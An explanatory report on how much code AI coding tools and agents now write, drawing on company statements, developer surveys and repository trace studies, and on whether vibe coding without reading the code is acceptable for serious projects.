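# How much software is written with AI coding tools, and whether "vibe coding" works in serious projects

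## What vibe coding is, and what makes a project serious

AI coding tools write or change software from instructions in ordinary language. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and code and use them to generate more. These tools now write a large part of new code, though published estimates of the share range from about a tenth to 100%. "Vibe coding" means using these tools by describing the software and accepting the code without reading it closely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term in February 2025. Few programmers object to vibe coding for a weekend experiment, but they have argued ever since about whether it is acceptable for software that other people depend on.

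### How a change reaches users

Most programming changes software that already exists, and in a shared project each change goes through several steps. A programmer who wants to add a "forgot password" link to a website, for example, first writes a draft on her own copy of the code. When a piece of it works, she makes a commit, which records a set of changes in the project's history with an author's name, a date and a short message. Then she opens a pull request. GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's shared code, defines this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a parallel version of the project) into another.

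The pull request gathers what her colleagues need to judge the change. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, her description and their comments appear in one place, the commits in another, and the results of automated checks in a third. The checks include tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with what it should be. Code review also happens in the pull request. Another person, or now often a tool, examines the change and comments on particular lines. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change into the main codebase. At the next release it goes out to users and becomes production code, which is code running in a product or service that people rely on.

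A team can skip nearly all of this. Someone working alone can commit straight to the main codebase and publish a minute later. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* explains that project owners can require an approving review before any merge and can also turn on automatic merging. A merged pull request therefore doesn't prove that a person read the code.

Figures about AI and programming disagree largely because each measures only one of these steps. A company can count all the lines its AI tools drafted, or only those that were merged. Outsiders can see the commits and pull requests of public projects but not the drafting, so they depend on agent traces, which are marks such as a co-author line that names an AI tool. Releases show whether the extra code reached users. How well the code held up is visible only after the merge, in later edits, repairs and security holes.

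### Where the AI comes in

The oldest of the current tools work as autocomplete. The programmer begins a line, the tool suggests the rest, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. With chat, the programmer describes a need and gets back code, tests or a fix, either in a separate window or inside the editor, where the tool can change the selected lines directly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes a move from autocomplete to chat and toward agents.

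A coding agent handles a whole task. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents as systems that complete programming tasks by running shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), working with files and running tests. Given the "forgot password" task, an agent would search the project for the login page, edit several files, run the tests, try again if they failed, and return a finished change, often as a pull request. Code is AI-assisted if a person wrote it with some help from autocomplete or chat, and agent-written if an agent wrote the first draft, even if a person edited it afterwards.

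Many professionals shifted to agents quickly. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates the shift to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a model programmers used through the agent Claude Code. Martin Fowler, who had programmed for almost four decades, last wrote code by hand late that year and has shipped plenty of code since.

How much the AI writes and how much the person reads are separate matters. *Coding With AI* (2025), which draws on the accounts of industrial practitioners, makes a similar distinction, sorting AI-based coding by how heavily the LLM is involved and how much engineering effort the human puts in. A person may spend an hour studying a change that an agent wrote entirely, while a programmer using plain autocomplete may accept suggestions all afternoon and read almost nothing.

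### Karpathy's definition and Willison's line

Karpathy introduced vibe coding in a post on X on 2 February 2025, describing it as coding in which you "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the post in full. Karpathy spoke his requests aloud to an AI-equipped editor, even asking it to halve the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the setting. He accepted every change and no longer read the diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back in without comment, and when the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension. He considered this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

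Vibe coders judge a program by its behaviour. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, treats this as the practice's distinguishing feature. The developer watches whether the output runs as expected and does not try to follow the logic underneath. The weakness is that running a program shows only how it behaves in the situations someone happened to try.

Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, drew the boundary that most later writers cite. He set it out in comments to the news site Ars Technica, which he published on 6 March 2025 in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?* (Willison, 2025). Even if an LLM wrote every line of a program, he argued, you are not vibe coding if you have reviewed, tested and understood all of it. You have used the LLM "as a typing assistant". Two weeks later he gave his rule for production code, which is that he commits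 nothing he could not explain to somebody else, regardless of who or what typed it.

Under this definition, the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much vibe coding is going on. A project written entirely by agents contains none if somebody read and understood each change, while a project that is a tenth AI-written contains some if nobody looked at that tenth.

Willison recommended vibe coding to both beginners and experts, and by then had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments. Karpathy practised it less than his post suggested. In a reply that Willison (2025) posted on 23 March, Karpathy said that he rarely went "full out" and more often looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. He also expected the definitions to take some time to settle.

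### How the term widened

The meaning of "vibe coding" has not settled yet. Willison complained in March 2025 that people used the term for any code written with AI help. Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year that November, and the definition Euronews (2025) reported involves prompting an AI in natural language, with no requirement that the code go unread. In September 2026, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in Engadget's *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?* that the term has more to do with letting AI handle minor problems during coding than with letting it build software from scratch, which is nearly the opposite of Karpathy's weekend projects.

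Researchers also use the term broadly. Siddeeq and colleagues selected their sources with a minimum definition, in which a person states intent mainly in natural language and an LLM generates and revises the code. The definition doesn't specify how closely anyone reviews the result. They treat Karpathy's strict version as one end of a range that extends to structured validation with tests and human review. Of the 239 sources that addressed their question about definitions, 69% framed vibe coding as turning natural language into code, about a third as agentic development and 24% as AI-assisted development (a source could count more than once). Leaving review out of the definition helps in gathering literature but makes it harder to determine whether people need to read the code.

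Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, calls vibe coding a "suitcase term" that people apply to both a weekend hack and a disciplined workflow under human oversight. Two engineers can then disagree about whether vibe coding works in production when one means agent-written code that a colleague checked and the other means code that nobody looked at. Defining vibe coding narrowly, as accepting AI-written code without reading it closely, avoids this confusion.

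In October 2025, Willison's *Vibe engineering* proposed that phrase for the professional version, and he enjoyed the mismatch between its two words. Osmani thought "vibe" carried too much baggage to use with a chief technology officer, for example when describing work on a payment system. Karpathy's term, "agentic engineering", caught on. He proposed it on 4 February 2026 in a post reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026). He recalled that a year earlier LLMs were weak enough that people vibe coded mostly for fun, in demos and throwaway projects. Programming through agents was now becoming the default for professionals, but "with more oversight and scrutiny". He chose "agentic" because 99% of the time you are not writing the code directly, and "engineering" because there is a skill to learn. The aim was to gain the speed of agents without losing software quality. In a later talk,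 quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he added that "You're still responsible for your software just as before."

What counts as oversight is less clear. Osmani says developers should review each change as rigorously as they would a teammate's and keep out any module they cannot explain. Willison held much the same view until he noticed that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production, as he admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026). For a routine job, such as a web address that runs a database query and returns the results, he expects Claude Code to get it right and to add tests. He compares this to using an image-resizing service from another team in a large company, where he would read the documentation and open the code only if something went wrong. But the comparison makes him uncomfortable because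 Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust the next piece when he shouldn't.

By his own 2025 definition, some of that production code is vibe coded, or nearly so. Unlike Karpathy's weekend projects, it is backed by tests and long experience. Whether those are enough depends on what the code is for.

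### What separates a toy from a serious project

*Software Engineering at Google* describes software engineering as "programming integrated over time". It distinguishes software engineering from programming by time, scale, and trade-offs with higher stakes. Unlike a script that runs once, a system that runs for ten years has to keep working as people change it, and nobody can foresee most of those changes at the start.

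The simplest test of a serious project is whether its bugs can hurt anyone besides its maker. Willison tells people to go ahead with vibe coding personal tools whose bugs hurt only themselves, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" in software for others, because other people's information is at stake. He warns beginners about less obvious hazards too. A program that handles passwords or access keys can expose them. A program that calls a paid service can run up a bill, and he had seen stories of people who owed thousands of dollars after vibe coding against a service with no spending limit. The harm from a failure also depends on whether anyone notices it and can undo it. A blank chart does little harm because it is easy to notice and fix.

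How long a project is expected to last matters because someone will have to change the code later. Todd Wardzinski of Red Hat, a business software company, argues in *The uncomfortable truth about vibe coding* (2026) that many vibe-coded projects become very hard to change at around three months. The owner changes one small thing, four other features break, and the repairs break something else. He attributes this to the prompts being obsolete as soon as the code exists, so nothing records why the program works as it does. The three-month figure is his impression and not based on a count of projects, but the mechanism seems plausible.

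Size and age make this worse. Wardzinski notes that no one can keep all of a large codebase in their head, and that the model takes in only fragments at a time. An old codebase also contains many decisions that nobody can explain because the people who made them have left. The number of maintainers matters too, because a person working alone can live with code that only they understand, or that nobody does, but ten people changing the same files cannot.

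A serious project is one with real users or data, a long expected life, several maintainers and serious consequences if it fails. These traits do not always occur together. Fifty lines of code that move money between accounts are serious despite their size, while a large hobby game may harm no one. Serious projects also usually contain low-risk components, such as a throwaway script or an internal chart. A project can also become serious over time. Willison warned in his comments to Ars Technica that a good enough prototype often comes under pressure to go into production, even though its code has not improved.

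How much a bug matters depends on the setting. Wardzinski mentions a developer who built a working flashcard app, with editable cards and stored data, from prompts alone. Suppose the AI gave such an app a save function that adds a new record whenever a request arrives. Saving works normally until the owner's phone loses its signal after the server has stored a card but before the app receives the reply. The app then sends the request again, and the server stores a second copy. The owner deletes it and forgets about it.

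In a payment service, where each record is a charge to a customer's account, the same function would make a customer pay twice when a reply is lost. If that happens once in 10,000 requests, a person who makes 20 flashcards a day would get a duplicate about every 500 days, while a service handling a million payments a day would overcharge about 100 customers daily. The usual fix is to give each request a unique number and have the server ignore numbers it has already handled. But someone who checks the function only by tapping the button on a good connection won't learn that it needs this fix. An engineer who knows payments would probably notice the omission when reading the code. A test that simulates a lost reply would also catch it, if a person or an AI thought to write one.

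The remaining questions are what share of code AI now writes and how much of that code people must read before others can safely depend on it.

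## What companies and developers report about AI's share of code

Most published estimates of AI's share of code come from companies describing their own code or from surveys asking developers about theirs. Most company figures for 2026 are between 65% and 100%, while the survey averages range from about 27% to 53%.

### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company (Fortune, 2024). On 22 April 2026, in a statement quoted by IT Brief UK, he said that 75% of the company's new code was now "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn.

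As worded, the figure covers only new code at Google. The wording doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how much the AI must contribute before code qualifies. In June 2025 Pichai described an intermediate figure more loosely, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in a conversation excerpted on Amplenote that around 30% of Google's code "now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is". That sounds like AI-assisted code, including accepted autocomplete. If Google has counted the same way throughout, the 75% also includes autocomplete. If it has changed its method, the three figures don't form a single trend, although Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) presents them as one.

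In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). A June report by 404 Media, summarised in 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), described Google engineers who disputed how useful the tools were while management promoted them.

The claims of 100% come from individuals. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI had written all his code for more than two months and that he didn't "even make small edits by hand". He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon also answered "100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported both statements, along with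 a lower figure for Anthropic as a whole. Cherny had put the company at "pretty much 100%", but a spokesperson said 70% to 90%. Cherny is not a typical engineer, since he runs the team that makes Claude Code.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's preview in February 2025 (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, *When AI builds itself*). This is the clearest of the company figures because it specifies a month, a codebase and the point at which code is counted. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a post that had misreported the figure as a share of engineers.

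The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that engineer's code, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024, when nearly all the code was human-written. At a share of 87.5%, the remainder would equal the 2024 total. AI's share could therefore have risen this far mainly because there is much more code, while people write about as much as before. Some engineers have stopped writing code (one at Anthropic had not written a line in five months), so the human-written code is probably spread very unevenly among them. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026)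 notes.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). He added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which suggests that the 80% is more an impression than a count. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports a figure of 99%, but this is the share of an average engineer's output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) that come from the company's agent Codex rather than from ChatGPT. Both are AI products, and the calculation leaves out anything a person types.

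Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of its code at about 30% in April 2025, according to Nolan's article, and Snap has reported 65% for its new code. Meta's 2026 target is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit, according to *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*. Semafor described this as aiming for levels similar to Google's, but if all engineers produced the same amount, Meta could reach the target with AI involved in just under half of its code, since 65% of 75% is about 49%. "Using AI for" code is also a looser standard than having AI generate it.

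### What 15,000 developers told JetBrains

The most detailed survey comes from JetBrains, which sells code editors and AI coding tools. Between May and July 2026, it asked more than 15,000 professional developers to estimate how much of the code they had produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", how much they had written with some AI assistance, and how much they had written without any. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47% agent-written, 38% AI-assisted and 27% manual.

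These add up to 112%, mostly because respondents picked a band for each category, such as 1%–20% or 81%–99%, and JetBrains replaced each band with its midpoint before averaging. For example, a developer whose code is 90% agent-written, 6% AI-assisted and 4% manual would be counted as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111%, because the two smaller shares both fall in the 1%–20% band.

Some respondents probably also counted the same code twice. For example, a developer who reworked an agent's draft could put it under both "agents" and "some AI assistance". JetBrains discarded answers only if the lower ends of the bands added up to more than 150% or the upper ends to less than 80%. The totals for JetBrains' three groups of developers fit the double-counting explanation. The averages add up to about 105% for those who mostly use agents, 110% for those who mostly write code by hand, and 120% for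 the mixed group, where it is hardest to say who wrote what. Scaling the overall averages down to 100% gives roughly 42% agent-written, 34% AI-assisted and 24% manual, though this assumes that respondents inflated all three answers equally.

Few developers are close to the average on every measure. Around 22% got more than 80% of their code from agents. More than half wrote less than 20% of their code by hand, and one in five wrote none without AI help. JetBrains classes about 31% of developers as mostly using agents, 47% as mixing agents with assisted writing, and 23% as still writing most of their code themselves.

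The share of code written by agents varies by programming language. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, all common in web services, reported that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code on average, compared with 48% to 51% for Java and Python developers. C and C++ developers relied on agents least and wrote 38% of their code by hand, compared with 27% for developers overall. Much of the world's operating-system and device software is written in C and C++, and small memory errors in it can crash a machine or open a security hole, which may partly explain why these developers use agents less.

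Regional differences are larger. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers got more than 80% of their code from agents, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK. About a quarter of senior developers passed the 80% mark, as did a smaller fraction of juniors, who leaned more toward AI-assisted writing. Senior developers may be better at describing a task and spotting a bad result, but the survey doesn't show whether they read the code more closely.

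The results also vary with the tool. Among developers who mainly use Codex, 42% passed the 80% mark, compared with 32% for Claude Code and 28% for the editor Cursor. A survey that recruited mostly one toolmaker's customers could therefore produce very different results. JetBrains reweighted its sample by region, employment, language and familiarity with its own products to limit this problem.

Weighting can't correct for errors in people's memories, though. Hardly any developers track which lines they wrote and which AI wrote, and a developer may remember a feature an agent built but forget many small edits made by hand. The categories are also hard to apply, because it isn't obvious whether a function is still "fully generated" after a developer renames two variables and fixes a condition.

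### DX and Sonar

DX sells software for measuring how engineering teams perform, and every quarter it asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports an average of 27.4% across more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. DX had expected a bigger rise after better models came out in late 2025, and suspected that most teams had not yet changed how they worked.

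The share of AI-authored code rose sharply in the next quarter. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gave a preliminary 51.9% in June, and DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) revised this to 52.7% in July. The size of the rise is uncertain because the July report puts the first quarter at 34% instead of 27.4%. DX may have changed its averaging method, since the first-quarter newsletter averaged developers' answers, while the June one averaged the answers within each company. Even from the higher starting point, the share rose by more than 18 percentage points in three months.

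DX defines AI-authored code as code AI generated "without major human rewrites", but it treats the percentages developers report as estimates of how much of their coding work they delegate, because it assumes they answer by thinking about how often they ask AI to do something. If so, developers delegated about half of their coding work in spring 2026, and AI's share of the resulting lines could be higher or lower.

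An automatic measure would help settle this. DX promised one based on version-control records in its first-quarter newsletter, and mentioned it again in June under the name AI Code Insights. The July report does not list AI's share of code among its automatically collected metrics, so the 52.7% is probably still self-reported. DX expects errors in both directions, because developers may undercount what agents do on their own and may overcount if they think managers treat AI use as a sign of good performance.

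Sonar, which makes tools that check code for faults, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with JetBrains' 47%, because Sonar's wording covers both agent-written code and much of what JetBrains calls AI-assisted. Together, those two categories make up about three quarters of the JetBrains total after scaling, which is more than 30 points above Sonar's figure. Rapid adoption between 2025 and mid-2026 probably explains a good deal of the gap. The word "significantly" in Sonar's wording probably explains some more, since it excludes light help.

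### Why a survey can find 47% where a company finds 75%

| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Whose estimate | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, on Sonar | 2025 | Code committed or contributed, generated or significantly assisted by AI | Developers and managers | 42% |
| DX | January–March 2026 | Merged code that AI wrote | Developers | 27.4% |
| IT Brief UK, on Google | April 2026 | All new code at Google | The company | 75% |
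| The Next Web, on Anthropic | May 2026 | Code merged into production | The company | More than 80% |
| DX | April–June 2026 | AI-authored code | Probably developers | 52.7% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Last month's work code, fully agent-written | Developers | 47% |

The companies report AI's share of their code, while the surveys average the shares that individual developers report. Suppose one developer writes 1,000 lines by hand in a month and a colleague merges 9,000 lines written by agents. A survey of the two would find an average of 50%, but AI wrote 90% of their code. If the heaviest users of agents also produce the most code, as seems likely, the survey averages understate AI's share of all new code. Google and Anthropic employees also have early access to strong tools and good reason to use them, so the two companies' shares would probably be above average however they were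 measured.

AI's share of lines can also overstate its share of the work. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, which it attributes to AI writing more lines than people do. If AI builds half of a project's features but uses twice as many lines for each as people do, it writes two thirds of the code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the result may also depend heavily on whether it includes single-use scripts and commands. AI can produce hundreds of these, and most never reach a shared codebase.

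Nearly all the companies publishing these estimates sell related products. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding models, JetBrains sells AI tools, and DX and Sonar sell products that help companies manage or check the code. This is a reason for caution, especially about round numbers announced at conferences, but it doesn't show that any particular figure is wrong. Anthropic's official figures were lower than its own engineer's, and JetBrains opened its article by questioning the boast that AI writes 100% of someone's code.

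### How many developers vibe code at work

Even an accurate share would not show how much AI-generated code people read. Google's phrase "approved by engineers" means that a person accepted the change, which could follow an hour of close reading or a glance at passed tests. In October 2024, Pichai's phrase was "reviewed and accepted by engineers", as quoted by Al-Sibai in *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*. The later wording may have dropped "reviewed" by accident, and Jacobs used the word when describing the 2026 figure in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Outside large companies, approval may leave no record. Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents' work on public GitHub projects, found a review record on only 3.5% of Codex's merged pull requests.

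*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Nearly 72% of developers said vibe coding was not part of their professional work, and a further 5% said so emphatically, which leaves at most 23% who might do it. But the survey described vibe coding as generating entire applications from prompts and didn't mention whether anyone reads the code. The 23% could therefore include developers who studied every line of an application they generated, and leave out developers who accepted unread changes to an old payment system.

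The answers also predate the shift to agents in late 2025, and the sample isn't random. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now take their questions to an AI are probably underrepresented, and they may well be the most inclined to vibe code.

The closest question in the October 2026 results is about trust. Of the 14,304 people who answered it in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Another 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most of their work. Just under 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The 48% could include many vibe coders, since someone who clicks a button and sees the right result has easily verified the output,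 though the last group might seem the most likely to skip reading the code.

Two other Stack Overflow findings do not show that people keep AI code under close control. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The 20% figure covers the running of live systems, whose code may still be AI-written. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey from that spring, which found that 59% of respondents used agents and that the agents remained mostly monitored at work. But monitoring an agent can mean approving each command it runs without reading the code it writes.

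## What can be counted in code repositories

Researchers can also estimate AI's share from the code itself, either by searching for traces that coding agents leave or by training a program to tell AI-written code from human code. Counts for 2026 range from under 1% of commits in fifteen large open-source projects to more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub. They differ mostly because they cover different projects and different traces.

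### Searching for agent traces

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts the traces that agents leave into four kinds. Some agents commit under their own account, which anyone can look up. Others add a line to the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code" or a co-author credit. Aider adds "(aider)" to the programmer's name. The hardest agents to spot leave only a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for Claude Code.

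Searching for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an AI tool's commits. Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, Claude Code's own account had made 28,154 commits. When they also searched commit messages for the line crediting Claude Code, the total rose to 850,157, or 30 times as many. That total is a minimum, because users can turn the credit line off.

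Which agent appears most often also depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted. In an earlier dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 814,522 are attributed to OpenAI's Codex and only 5,137 to Claude Code. Commit counts show the reverse, with 850,157 for Claude Code and 843 for Codex. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the two agents. Claude Code usually commits directly and adds its name to the commit, while Codex's changes tend to arrive through pull requests that the project "squashes" when merging. Squashing combines all of a pull request's commits into one, which can remove the agent's name.

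Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 detections by hand to find out how often their searches raised false alarms. Every match on an agent's own account was correct, as were 92% of the configuration file matches. Commit-message matches were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 snapshot and about 90% of the time in the April 2026 one. Author-name matches were slightly more accurate than commit-message matches in the first snapshot and slightly less accurate in the second, partly because some programmers are named Claude. Checking detections by hand can't measure how much the searches missed, because nobody has a full list of agent-written commits to compare them with.

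### Training a classifier

A classifier can pick out AI code that carries no trace. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, built one for functions in the programming language Python (named blocks of code that each do a particular job). For examples known to be human-written, they used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. They added some from later collections because programming style changes over time, bringing the total to about 4,000.

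To get AI-written functions for comparison, they had one LLM describe each human-written function in English and a second LLM write a function from the description. The two versions did much the same job, which pushed the classifier to learn how AI code differs in style and structure rather than which tasks AI tends to be given.

Daniotti and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.964 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time.

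The share of functions that a classifier flags as AI-written is still misleading, because the number of AI functions it misses rarely equals the number of human ones it wrongly flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 90% of AI functions, 10% of human ones, and 34% of all functions in a sample. If AI's true share is *y*, then 0.34 = 0.9*y* + 0.1(1 − *y*), so *y* is 30%. Daniotti and colleagues corrected all their estimates this way, using error rates from their labelled examples.

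Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions by US contributors in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. They counted a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. Their later journal version puts the US share at 29%, based on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. The estimated US share was near zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A gradual change in human style wouldn't produce jumps at those dates, so the classifier was probably detecting AI.

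This result is now historical, since the data end two months before Claude Code's preview. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may well write differently, so the classifier would need retraining before being used on code from 2026. The 0.964 figure is for unedited functions written from a description. The classifier might do worse on code that a programmer has reworked, or that an agent has matched to the style of the surrounding files. The estimate covers only open-source projects in one language.

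### GitHub's 40%

The broadest current count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity across its site, as described by Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million of these agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

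The much lower figure of 17 million agent pull requests a month that circulated earlier in 2026 is consistent with the 110 million. Claw Times (2026), which credits the news site The Information, dates the 17 million to March and gives roughly 4 million for September 2025. A sixth of 110 million is about 18 million, so the two sources nearly agree on the March figure. The number of agent pull requests then grew very fast between March and September 2026.

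These figures also imply that pull requests without a detected agent increased. If 18 million was 17% of March's total, there were about 90 million others that month, and there could have been as many as 165 million in September. Some of that growth is probably agent work that GitHub didn't detect, which is why the company calls its figure a floor. People may also have produced more with autocomplete and chat.

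The 40% is a share of pull requests, not of code. A one-word correction counts the same as a new feature, and a pull request counts as the agent's even if a person rewrote most of it before the merge. Agents' pull requests are probably larger than average, since 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. If so, agents' share of the lines of code would be higher than their share of pull requests. The figure also leaves out commits that go straight into the main codebase, and many people who work alone save their changes that way.

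GitHub's chief operating officer, quoted by Claw Times, said there were 1 billion commits in 2025, while *Octoverse* gives 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025 and 34.3 billion for the following year. The two sources' figures can't be counts of the same thing, so a growth rate calculated from one to the other would be meaningless.

Outsiders detect fewer agents than GitHub does. Amplifying, which samples public pull requests, found marks left by agents on 32.5% of them in late September and on 21% at the end of October. Claude Code's weekly count was falling in October, which may explain part of the drop, but its size over five weeks suggests the sample is also noisy. Amplifying can count an agent's work exactly only if the agent acts through its own bot, as Devin and Google's Jules do. Codex's command-line version leaves no public mark.

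### Why established projects show lower shares

Agents' recorded share of pull requests is much smaller in the open-source projects that other software relies on than across GitHub as a whole. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation classes as critical, including the web platform Node.js. Agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in these repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Across GitHub, the share had already reached 17% in March 2026.

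The shares are lower still for the most heavily used code. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers the 5,682 repositories behind the most depended-on packages (ready-made code that other programs build in). Commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The average for the first half of 2026 was 4.13%, while Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found under 1% in fifteen large projects over the same months. O'Grady counted two kinds of declaration and the paper counted four, which probably explains part of the difference.

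One reason for the gap is that agents do most of their work in new projects. The best evidence comes from two studies by the same team. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects that were active in 2025 and had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (users' bookmarks). By 21 February 2026, about 12% of them had agent configuration files or version-control settings to ignore such files. Of the rest, 11.5% had traces of agent use in their commits or pull requests, bringing the total to 22.2% of all the projects.

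The team's higher estimate of 28.7% allows for agent use that left no trace in commits. Only 61% of the projects with signs of agent files also had traceable agent commits. If the same rate holds for projects without such files, then about 21,220 of them used agents, rather than the 12,951 found through commits alone. Khosravani and Mockus found a similar rate, with Claude commits in 63.6% of the projects that had a Claude configuration file. But some projects with a file and no agent commits may have tried an agent once and given up. The more of these there are, the fewer traces are missing, and the more the 28.7% overstates adoption.

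False alarms are a smaller problem. Two of the researchers independently checked about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests, and the team found nine clear errors and a few dozen borderline cases.

The 22% to 29% figure is the share of projects in which someone had used an agent, not the share of code that agents wrote. In the median project with any traceable agent commits, those commits made up 6.7% of all commits since adoption.

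The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), applied the same method to nearly 12,800 projects created after August 2025. By early April, 72% to 76% of these showed agent use, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects. Among projects with agent files, 41% of the new ones had agent traces on more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the proportion among the older ones.

Even these figures probably miss a lot of agent work. The median commit that Robbes and colleagues classed as human added 29 lines in the new projects and 10 in the older ones. The team suspects that many of these commits in the new projects came from agents with the credit line switched off, because it doesn't believe that people suddenly began writing commits three times as large.

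However, the sample may exaggerate the contrast. To qualify, a new project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. Many new projects were also tools for AI agents, built by people who would naturally use agents. One developer had created 110 repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft had in the sample.

New projects that use agents also weigh heavily in GitHub's totals because they are very active. Among repositories created in 2026, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without, according to Rojas. GitHub warns that this is a correlation, and ambitious projects may be more likely to adopt agents. Either way, a site-wide share gives extra weight to the busiest users of agents, and a count of critical projects leaves most of them out.

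Large, established projects use agents, but sparingly. *Agentic Much?* found agent files in 16% of the largest tenth of projects by lines of code, compared with 7% of the smallest tenth, but agents accounted for a smaller share of commits in the largest projects. Adoption varied more with age, from about 26% of the youngest tenth to 8% of the oldest.

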